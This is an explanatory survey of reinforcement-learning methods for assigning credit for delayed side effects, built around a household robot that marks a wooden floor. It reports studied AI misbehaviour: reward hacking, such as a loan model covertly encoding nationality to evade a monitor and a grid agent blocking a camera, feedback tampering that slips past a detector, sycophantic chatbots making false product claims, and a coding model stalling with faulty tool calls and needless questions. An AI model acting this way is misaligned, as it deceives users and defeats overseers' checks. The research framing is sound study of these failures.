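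Kim and colleagues show that such models can be easier to learn when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of actions. Many homes seem to be like this, since people come and go unpredictably but the effect of a wet mop on wood is fairly easy to predict. The most direct training data is pairs of outcomes where the action differs and everything else, including the randomness, is the same. A simulator can produce these pairs, but nobody can run the same day twice in a real house. The alternative is to train an ordinary model, infer the random inputs that would reproduce the recorded events, and rerun the model with those inputs and a different action.

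### A causal graph for activity suggestions

A designer who knows roughly how a side effect comes about can give the program a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a health app that suggests physical activity to people in cardiac rehabilitation. The app decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a suggestion. It is meant to improve how people feel about being active, which they report once a week, so there is only one result for every twelve decisions.

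Too many suggestions can put people off the app, and this side effect takes longer to appear than the benefit. Experts drew the graph with two main routes:

- **Benefit:** suggestion → steps in the next four hours and expected enjoyment of activity → feelings about activity at the end of the week
- **Burden:** suggestion → use of the app, wearing the activity tracker and answering daily surveys → perceived usefulness of the app at the end of the week → steps and expected enjoyment in the following week → feelings about activity at the end of that week

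People who tire of the suggestions may never complain, but may open the app less often or stop wearing the tracker. The program estimates perceived usefulness mainly from this behaviour. When Liu and colleagues fitted the estimate to data from an earlier trial, the weekly ratings of the app's usefulness received a weight of zero, because the behavioural measures already supplied the relevant information.

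The graph allows the program to respond to the burden before it affects people's feelings about activity. One change to the weekly reward adds a term for the change in perceived usefulness:

reward = estimated feelings at the end of the week + γ × new usefulness − old usefulness

With a discount factor of 0.9, the added term is −0.2 if usefulness stays at 2 and −0.65 if it falls to 1.5. This difference appears about a week before the fall in usefulness would show in the main outcome. In principle, adding such a term doesn't change the best long-run policy.

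The other important change is reward redistribution, which here divides the weekly reward among the twelve decisions. Each decision's share depends on the situation at the time and the intermediate effects in the graph that the program observed afterwards. If someone walks more in the four hours after one suggestion and ignores another, the two decisions can receive different shares even though they led to the same weekly report.

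Liu and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulator fitted to 28 participants from the earlier trial. They ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people over 36 weeks, and compared the learning methods with sending suggestions at random half the time:

| Simulated environment | Average effect size of suggestions | Learning with the weekly reward alone | With the usefulness term and redistribution |
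|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger burden | about 0.2 | no better than random | slightly better |
| As fitted to the data | about 0.5 | no better than random | slightly better |
| Stronger benefit | about 0.8 | no better than random | clearly better |

Adding the usefulness term without redistribution also did no better than sending at random. A weekly discount factor of 0.9 worked better than one of 0.5, which gives little weight to results more than two weeks away.

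The results are encouraging for redistribution but give less evidence about delayed side effects. The improvement was clearest when Liu and colleagues strengthened the fast route through steps, and small when they strengthened the burden. They also used the graph in building the simulator, so the tests couldn't show what would happen if the experts had left out an important arrow. Liu and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the system is to such mistakes. They planned to use both changes in a real trial starting in autumn 2026.

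### Locating the responsible step in an agent's log

Software agents built on language models keep logs of what they did, and another language model can read the log to look for the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three ways to do this. The model can read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or decide which half of the log contains the mistake and repeat the search within that half. The model has to judge which half to keep because a mistaken decision may leave no visible sign.

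The original dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Its labels mark the earliest critical error in each run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two measures researchers usually report. Agent accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the model identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the proportion in which it identifies the exact step.

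Step accuracy is the relevant measure for credit assignment, and it remains low. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the best result on Who&When at about 14 per cent. *FALAT* (2026) reports higher figures for a method that follows the dependencies between steps:

| Method | Algorithm-generated logs | Hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT, exact step | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Best single language model, exact step | 38.8% | 18.9% |
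| FALAT, responsible agent | 68.0% | 73.0% |

These results are much better than guessing, since a log can have dozens or hundreds of steps, but they are still too inaccurate for training on single complaints. On the hand-crafted logs, the program would blame the wrong step about seven times in ten. Repeated complaints might cancel out these errors if they were scattered across different steps. But Shah points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. If the model kept choosing the more visible step, more data would reinforce the error, as it did when the curtains were blamed.

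The labels may be part of the difficulty. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labelling the decisive step is expensive, can require expert knowledge and often has no clear answer. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the creators of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, started with successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. Each of the dataset's 12,326 logs is therefore labelled by a counterfactual comparison, between the same run with and without the error, rather than by judging a failure afterwards.

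Shah applies the same idea to finding the cause. His program changes one step in a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there several times, and measures how much the results change. In artificial tests with known causes, it found the pivotal step. This is practical for software whose surroundings the program can restore, but not for the household robot, because nobody can return the kitchen to exactly how it was the day before.

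These benchmarks concern task failures, not side effects. The mechanistic study defines a failed run as one with an incorrect final answer. By that standard, a robot that cleaned the floor but marked the wood would have succeeded, and its log would not be in the dataset. Shah's examples of failure are closer to side effects, since they include an agent leaking data and issuing a refund it shouldn't have, but the artificial tests don't show how well the method handles such cases in practice.

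### When several actions cause the harm together

Changing one action at a time gives odd results when actions combine. In the earlier case where damage needs both mopping and heating, changing either one would have prevented the damage, so each gets a blame of 1 and the total is 2. Suppose instead that the robot leaves a wet mop on a board and overfills a plant pot beside it, and either would have marked the wood. The wood would still be marked if only one action were changed, so neither gets any blame.

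Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result, avoid both problems. The program replaces the actions with alternatives one after another and notes how much the outcome changes each time. It averages the changes for each action over every possible order:

| | Both actions needed | Either action enough |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for each, changing one action at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Replacement that prevents the damage | the first | the second |
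| Shapley value for each action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the two actions comes first in half of the orders, so they share the blame equally in both cases. The shares always add up to the difference between what happened and what would have happened if all the actions had been replaced.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. A day of 920 actions has far too many possible sets of replacements to try them all, so the paper's program would sample some. It needs a model or simulator to work out what would have followed each one.

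In a task with 100 steps, only two of which could matter, the new method beat all the others when rewards were noisy, though several did as well or better without noise. In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting smaller immediate rewards. Every other method had failed by the time the sequence reached 15 steps. The new method needed fewer episodes, but not less simulation overall, and it did worse on the longest sequences because a random set of replacements almost always broke them. A mark that depended on many of the robot's 920 steps would probably cause the same problem.

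Each action's share of the blame also depends on what replaces it in the comparison. During training, Li and colleagues replace it with whatever the agent's current policy would normally do. Suppose the robot mops on half of all days and, independently, turns up the heating on half of all days. Each action then gets 0.375 of the blame for damage that needs both. If the robot does both every day, the replacements are the same as the original actions, so neither gets any blame. This method is therefore poor for judging a harmful habit, though reasonable for measuring unusual behaviour. The designer could use other replacements, such as random actions or those of a known safe policy.

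Equal shares of the blame may also not settle what the robot should change. If the damage takes both actions, the robot could avoid it by giving up one, and the owner may much prefer to give up the heating than the clean floors. If either action alone is enough to cause the damage, the robot has to change both.

### When the model does not contain the effect

A comparison can find only causes that the model represents. If the robot's model doesn't connect water with marks on wood, it predicts an unmarked floor whether the mop is on the boards or in the bucket. A comparison with inaction then gives a penalty of 0, however many steps it covers.

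Adding the observed mark doesn't necessarily help. If no action in a counterfactual model can produce a mark, the model can only attribute it to outside influences. The program keeps those influences fixed when it changes the action, so it would predict that the mark would have appeared even with the mop in the bucket, and rule out the mop as the cause with complete confidence. A missing arrow in an expert's graph would have a similar effect, since a program that divides rewards along the known routes can't assign credit along an unknown one.

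Hindsight credit assignment is less vulnerable because it doesn't require a model of how water damages wood. If the robot varies its behaviour and records both where it left the mop and whether the floor was marked, it can learn the connection from repeated experience.

A language model reading the log might do better on the first few complaints, since its training text probably mentions water marks. That text would help less with a side effect specific to one house.

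A late disapproval is still useful when the robot's model is incomplete. If the owner keeps finding marks that the robot can explain only as chance, the model may be missing a cause. The robot could then ask the owner about the marks or vary its habits to see which ones affect them.

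## Judging actions before or after their consequences are known

If a robot's model doesn't connect water with marks on wood, the robot can't trace a complaint about a mark back to its mopping. But its owner may know enough to object before any damage occurs, and TAMER relies on this foresight. An owner who doesn't foresee the damage can give a useful opinion only after the mark appears. Researchers have built training methods around both kinds of judgement but disagree about whether later consequences should influence training at all.

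### Asking about an action the robot may not take

The simplest way to get an early judgement is for the robot to propose each action and wait for an answer. With steps of 1.5 seconds, the owner would have to answer 920 questions in 23 minutes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a version that doesn't hold the robot up. In decoupled approval, each step goes as follows:

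1. The program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy, an action a to take and an action k to ask about.
2. The agent takes a, and the person gives a score for k that allows for its long-term consequences.
3. The program adjusts the policy using the score for k: θ ← θ + α × score × ∇log π(k | s)

As in TAMER, the agent is myopic. The question names its action, so even a late reply applies to the right one.

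The program draws two actions because some actions distort the feedback itself. For example, an agent might find a button that raises all its scores. If the program asks about the action the agent has just taken, pressing the button gets the inflated score, but if it asks about a separately drawn action, the inflation raises the score of every possible answer equally on average and cancels out, as blame for irrelevant choices does in COACH.

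This could also protect the curtains. Suppose the robot opens them half the time, the owner finds a mark on 30 per cent of those occasions, and annoyance lowers whatever score the owner is giving at that moment by 1. The average effect on each score is:

| Which action the program asks about | Score for opening the curtains | Score for leaving them shut |
|---|---|---|
| The one the robot took | −0.3 | 0 |
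| One drawn separately | −0.15 | −0.15 |

With separate draws, both scores fall by the same amount, so the robot's preference doesn't change. This works only if the annoyance affects all answers equally. If the owner blamed the curtains in particular for the mark, only the score for opening them would fall, and decoupling wouldn't correct that. Uesato and colleagues say that their equivalent assumption is too strong for many real settings.

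They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where agents collected small apples worth 1 point and could end the episode by reaching a large one worth 10. The feedback reached the agent as the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
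|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic learning from approval seems to account for most of the improvement, and decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half. Each figure for the approval methods averages only two training runs. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with secure feedback, so the judge was unusually well informed. A human judge would have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging what happened.

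### MONA and the case against using outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make a more general case for judging actions in advance. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. They particularly want to prevent hacks that take several steps, since people may not recognise them. In each state, a MONA agent learns to take the action with the highest value of:

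rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

In MONA, the immediate reward, rᴵ, covers what the action achieves at once. The approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. MONA leaves out the rewards the agent receives later, which ordinary reinforcement learning would add.

Suppose leaving the mop on the floor saves a little time, worth 0.1, and the mark is worth −1 to the owner. The total then depends on what the owner knows:

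| Action | Immediate reward | Total if the owner foresees the mark | Total if the owner doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mop on the floor | 0.1 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Put the mop in the bucket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An owner who foresees that leaving the mop out will mark the floor teaches the robot to use the bucket, and no floor gets marked. An owner who doesn't foresee this teaches the robot to leave the mop out, and later complaints don't change the total.

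Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, a MONA agent learns the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from each new situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It chooses the step that would be best if the expert took over afterward, which can't be worse than the expert's own step.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

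In a programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its code passed them but did badly on a hidden set of better tests. MONA produced lower rewards during training but better results on the hidden tests.

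In the loan task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model kept these penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

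The remaining experiment used a grid world where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. The episode ended if a camera saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In each case, ordinary training passed a later reward back to an earlier action that had made the reward easier to get. The same process would pass a late penalty back to the action involving the mop. MONA removes this process, which eliminates one way to learn reward hacks but also a useful way to learn about delayed side effects.

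Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when outcomes influence the approval. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement of each rewritten application with the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent still didn't receive its own later rewards, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text, which the fixed model detected. The approval now rewarded text for its effect on the fixed model's decision instead of rewarding text that the overseer would understand and endorse.

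They therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. They list six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In the mop example, these might look as follows:

| How the owner arrives at a judgement | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Asks whether leaving the mop there would help them finish the cleaning |
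| Predicts how useful the action is if the robot carries on | Considers whether the robot is likely to pick up the mop in time |
| Consults a better predictor | Asks a flooring specialist |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | Carries on with the housework in a simulated home and sees how the floor ends up |
| Lets the robot finish in a simulator | Looks for marks at the end of the robot's simulated day |
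| Uses the real outcome | Waits for a mark, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect overseers will often do best by predicting how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. Consulting a specialist seems more promising for side effects that the owner wouldn't think of, because it adds knowledge without using the outcome. But the owner has to trust the specialist's reasons. In the loan task, for instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating.

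The main objection to judging actions in advance is that somebody has to foresee the side effect. A late complaint could still help if it changed what the owner approved of. After finding one mark and working out its cause, the owner could object the next time the robot proposed to leave the mop on the floor. This seems compatible with MONA's purpose, because the robot would learn only from reasons the owner understood. But the owner would have to do the credit assignment, and experiments on causal judgement suggest they may get it wrong.

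Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. An agent can still learn a single action that looks better than it is, and it won't learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't see. In 2025 they thought existing systems probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

### Showing people the outcome before they rate it

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach in *RLHS*, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". They are responding to the usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers soon after reading them. These ratings partly reflect what people expect to happen next, and the chatbot's answer can change that expectation.

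The argument compares two ways of valuing an interaction:

value in foresight = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

value in hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

Here z is the person's state of mind after the interaction, and U(s, z) is how well things turn out if the true situation is s and the person acts on what they now believe. Judging in foresight uses the person's own estimate of each situation's probability, b(s | z), while judging in hindsight uses P(s), which comes from a simulator that doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account.

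Suppose a talking version of the household robot proposes to leave the mop on the floor. The owner is certain that this will leave a mark and rates the plan −1. The robot then says that the wood is sealed, and the owner lowers their estimate of the chance of a mark to 10 per cent. The rating rises to −0.1, although the risk to the floor has not changed. If the owner rated a simulated outcome instead, the mark would still be there and the rating would still be −1. A robot trained on foresight ratings would therefore learn to reassure the owner, but hindsight ratings would not reward this.

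Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see a table of three options with their features and prices, but the customer had to ask about them. The training data came from simulated customers:

1. A language model playing the customer asked the chatbot about the options, then chose one or none.
2. The simulator revealed an outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer needed.
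3. The simulated customer compared two such interactions and said which was better. For the RLHF version, it did this without seeing the outcome.
4. The program trained the chatbot to produce the kind of interaction that customers preferred.

Training used 10,000 of these comparisons in each of the three settings. A purchase scored −1 for real benefit if it didn't meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise scored the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. In the shopping task, RLHF raised satisfaction ratings while real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

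Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one way or the other. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep it or return it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
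| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that delaying judgement can reveal harm that immediate ratings miss. But attribution was easy in this study, because the delay lasted only until the next part of the experiment and each participant had a single decision to evaluate.

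Attribution becomes difficult again when an agent takes many actions before the outcome, because an owner's rating of a simulated day covers all of them. Comparing two simulated days counterfactually could separate the actions' effects on the rating, but only if the program had picked out the action involving the mop as one worth changing.

Liang and colleagues chose simulation because exposing people to real consequences is difficult, both practically and ethically. They argue that the simulator can be the chatbot's own model of the world. Any mistakes in it are the same whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to exploit them through its answers. But if the simulator leaves out water damage, no simulated floor is damaged, and the owner approves of leaving the mop out. The simulation in the shopping study was easier because it only had to show whether a product had a listed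 feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in longer processes with several stages.

### Which mistakes each approach allows

Farquhar and colleagues responded to *RLHS* that misleading a customer is a single-step hack, which they would rather address by helping overseers judge individual answers. They argued that showing overseers the outcome creates a more serious problem by rewarding multi-step hacks, and cited their loan experiment as an example.

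The experiment supports their concern, but it doesn't show that judging in advance is better for every side effect. The household robot could go wrong in at least three ways:

| What happens | If the owner judges proposed actions | If the owner judges the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The owner doesn't know that water marks wood | The owner allows it, and the robot keeps leaving the mop out | The owner objects once a mark appears |
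| The robot wrongly says that the wood is sealed | The owner may believe it and approve | The mark is still there, so the owner objects |
| The robot moves a rug over the mark | The robot gains only if the owner sees a good reason to move the rug | The owner sees a tidy floor and approves |

Whether it is better to judge actions before or after their consequences are known depends on whether an owner is more likely to misjudge a plan or an outcome. Most owners could recognise a mark more easily than they could predict one, so judging afterwards seems better for a simple robot that cannot hide damage. The advantage shifts towards judging in advance as agents become better at controlling what people see afterwards.

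### Training assistants on users' reactions

OpenAI had a prominent failure with early ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

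The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. The usual tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

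In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

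This is close to what Liang and colleagues would predict. A user may enjoy hearing that an impulsive decision is brave, press thumbs-up, and regret the decision a month later. But the case is weaker evidence than their experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and reported no test of the ratings alone.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses somewhat later reactions to train Composer, its programming model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing versions of the model to users, observing how they respond, and turning the responses into rewards. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the description to March 2026, the signals include whether a user keeps the model's edit and whether they send a dissatisfied message afterwards. Keeping an edit is arguably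 better evidence than an immediate thumbs-up, because the user may have run the code by then.

According to a summary by daily.dev, Cursor could release a new version every five hours. The company reported that users' retention of edits rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These modest improvements are in the same kinds of reaction that the training rewarded, so they don't show how the code performed later.

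The model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making faulty requests to its software tools and by putting off editing with unnecessary questions. This resembles the household robot giving up the curtains and the plants.

The five-hour cycle also limits which consequences can count. If someone found a bug a week after an edit, Cursor could have released 33 newer versions by then. The complaint might still be useful, but Cursor would need a record of the edit and a way to connect the bug to it.

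### Predicting the late verdict

A program can avoid waiting by predicting the eventual judgement and training on the prediction. This goes further than correcting for labels that haven't arrived, because it uses early signs to estimate the consequences of each new action. Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, do this for hotel prices. A price affects bookings at once, but guests may change or cancel them 1 to 14 days later. These changes account for 20 to 40 per cent of revenue. The reward for setting a price therefore has two parts:

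reward = revenue now + later changes

Before training, Shen and Jaillet fit a statistical model to past bookings. The model uses details such as room type, customer type and date to predict what will happen to a new booking. The program substitutes this prediction for the unknown later changes and updates its estimate of the price's value immediately.

They prove that, in a simplified version, the remaining error in those values is at most proportional to:

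ε ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ε measures the error in the predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 100, because the same small mistake can affect every later step. Collecting more experience reduces random error but not the prediction error.

Shen and Jaillet tested the method in a simulator based on 61,619 hotel bookings, and compared it with a program that waited for the real outcomes:

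| Conditions in the simulator | Result of training on predictions |
|---|---|
| Stable | No detectable difference |
| Demand or competition changes, but the model's assumptions hold | Significantly better in 5 of 10 cases, by up to 12.4% |
| Customers behave in ways that the model can't represent | Revenue 1.4 to 2.6% lower, with no improvement in any of three tests |

The household robot might detect damp wood a minute after putting down the mop. If damp wood had led to disapproval in 40 of 50 past cases, the program could give the action −0.8 immediately, and a short credit window would be enough. But button presses, unlike hotel cancellations, don't record what they refer to, so the program would first need enough correctly attributed presses to learn that damp wood predicts disapproval. For a side effect unlike any in the past, it would predict about zero.

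An agent may also learn to satisfy the predictor instead of the owner. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering with the blocks, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. They then used the detector to penalise a new agent during training. That agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it. A robot trained against a fixed predictor of complaints could similarly end up causing the kinds of damage that the predictor misses.

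### Keeping effects reversible until the verdict arrives

A more cautious robot would avoid doing anything it couldn't undo until it knew what the owner wanted. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as a delayed specification assistance game. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible objectives. At a later step t, the person reveals the true objective in full, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can.

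Before the verdict, the agent should act so as to maximise the average of:

(1 − γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)

R̄(s) is the average reward for state s over all possible objectives. POWER(sₜ) measures how well the agent could still do from its state at step t, averaged over the same objectives. The agent therefore balances doing what the person probably wants now against staying able to do whatever they turn out to want.

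If the verdict has a fixed chance p of arriving at each step, the agent can solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × average of R(s) + p × average of V*(s)

V*(s) is the best total the agent could get from s once it knew the objective. The average wait for the verdict is 1 ÷ p steps, and the discount factor becomes (1 − p) × γ.

Suppose there is an even chance that the owner cares about the state of the room. An owner who cares gives 1 for every step with the room in order and 0 otherwise, and one who doesn't care gives 1 regardless. The robot can either move a chair, which takes 10 steps to put back, or leave a permanent mark. With a discount factor of 0.999, the part of R′ that concerns the future changes as follows:

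| State of the room | Average of V* | Loss per step, average wait of 920 steps | Loss per step, average wait of 57,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair out of place | 995 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Mark on the floor | 500 | 0.54 | 0.009 |

The loss for the mark is 100 times that for the chair, because only the chair can be put back. In both cases, the rest of R′ falls by about 0.5 per step while the room is out of order. In the table, the loss of future options also counts for less when the expected wait is longer. If the agent expects never to hear from the owner, it does best by following its average guess about what they want.

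This formula needs no credit assignment, mainly because the person's message contains the whole objective, whereas a late button press reveals only that something was wrong. The model also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect when the message arrives, which is false for a robot that keeps the curtains shut.

The objective resembles the comparisons with inaction in attainable utility preservation, and likewise works only if the robot can predict that a wet mop will leave a mark. The robot must also consider it possible that the owner cares about marks. Turner and colleagues warn that keeping options open can be harmful. An agent might stop people from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its current objective, or move so far away that nobody could easily reach it.

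Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. In the mop example, the robot can prevent the mark by picking up the mop during the first 20 minutes, but the owner doesn't complain until minute 23. To let the owner decide in time, the robot would have to use the bucket until it had an answer, or ask about the mop before the water soaked in.
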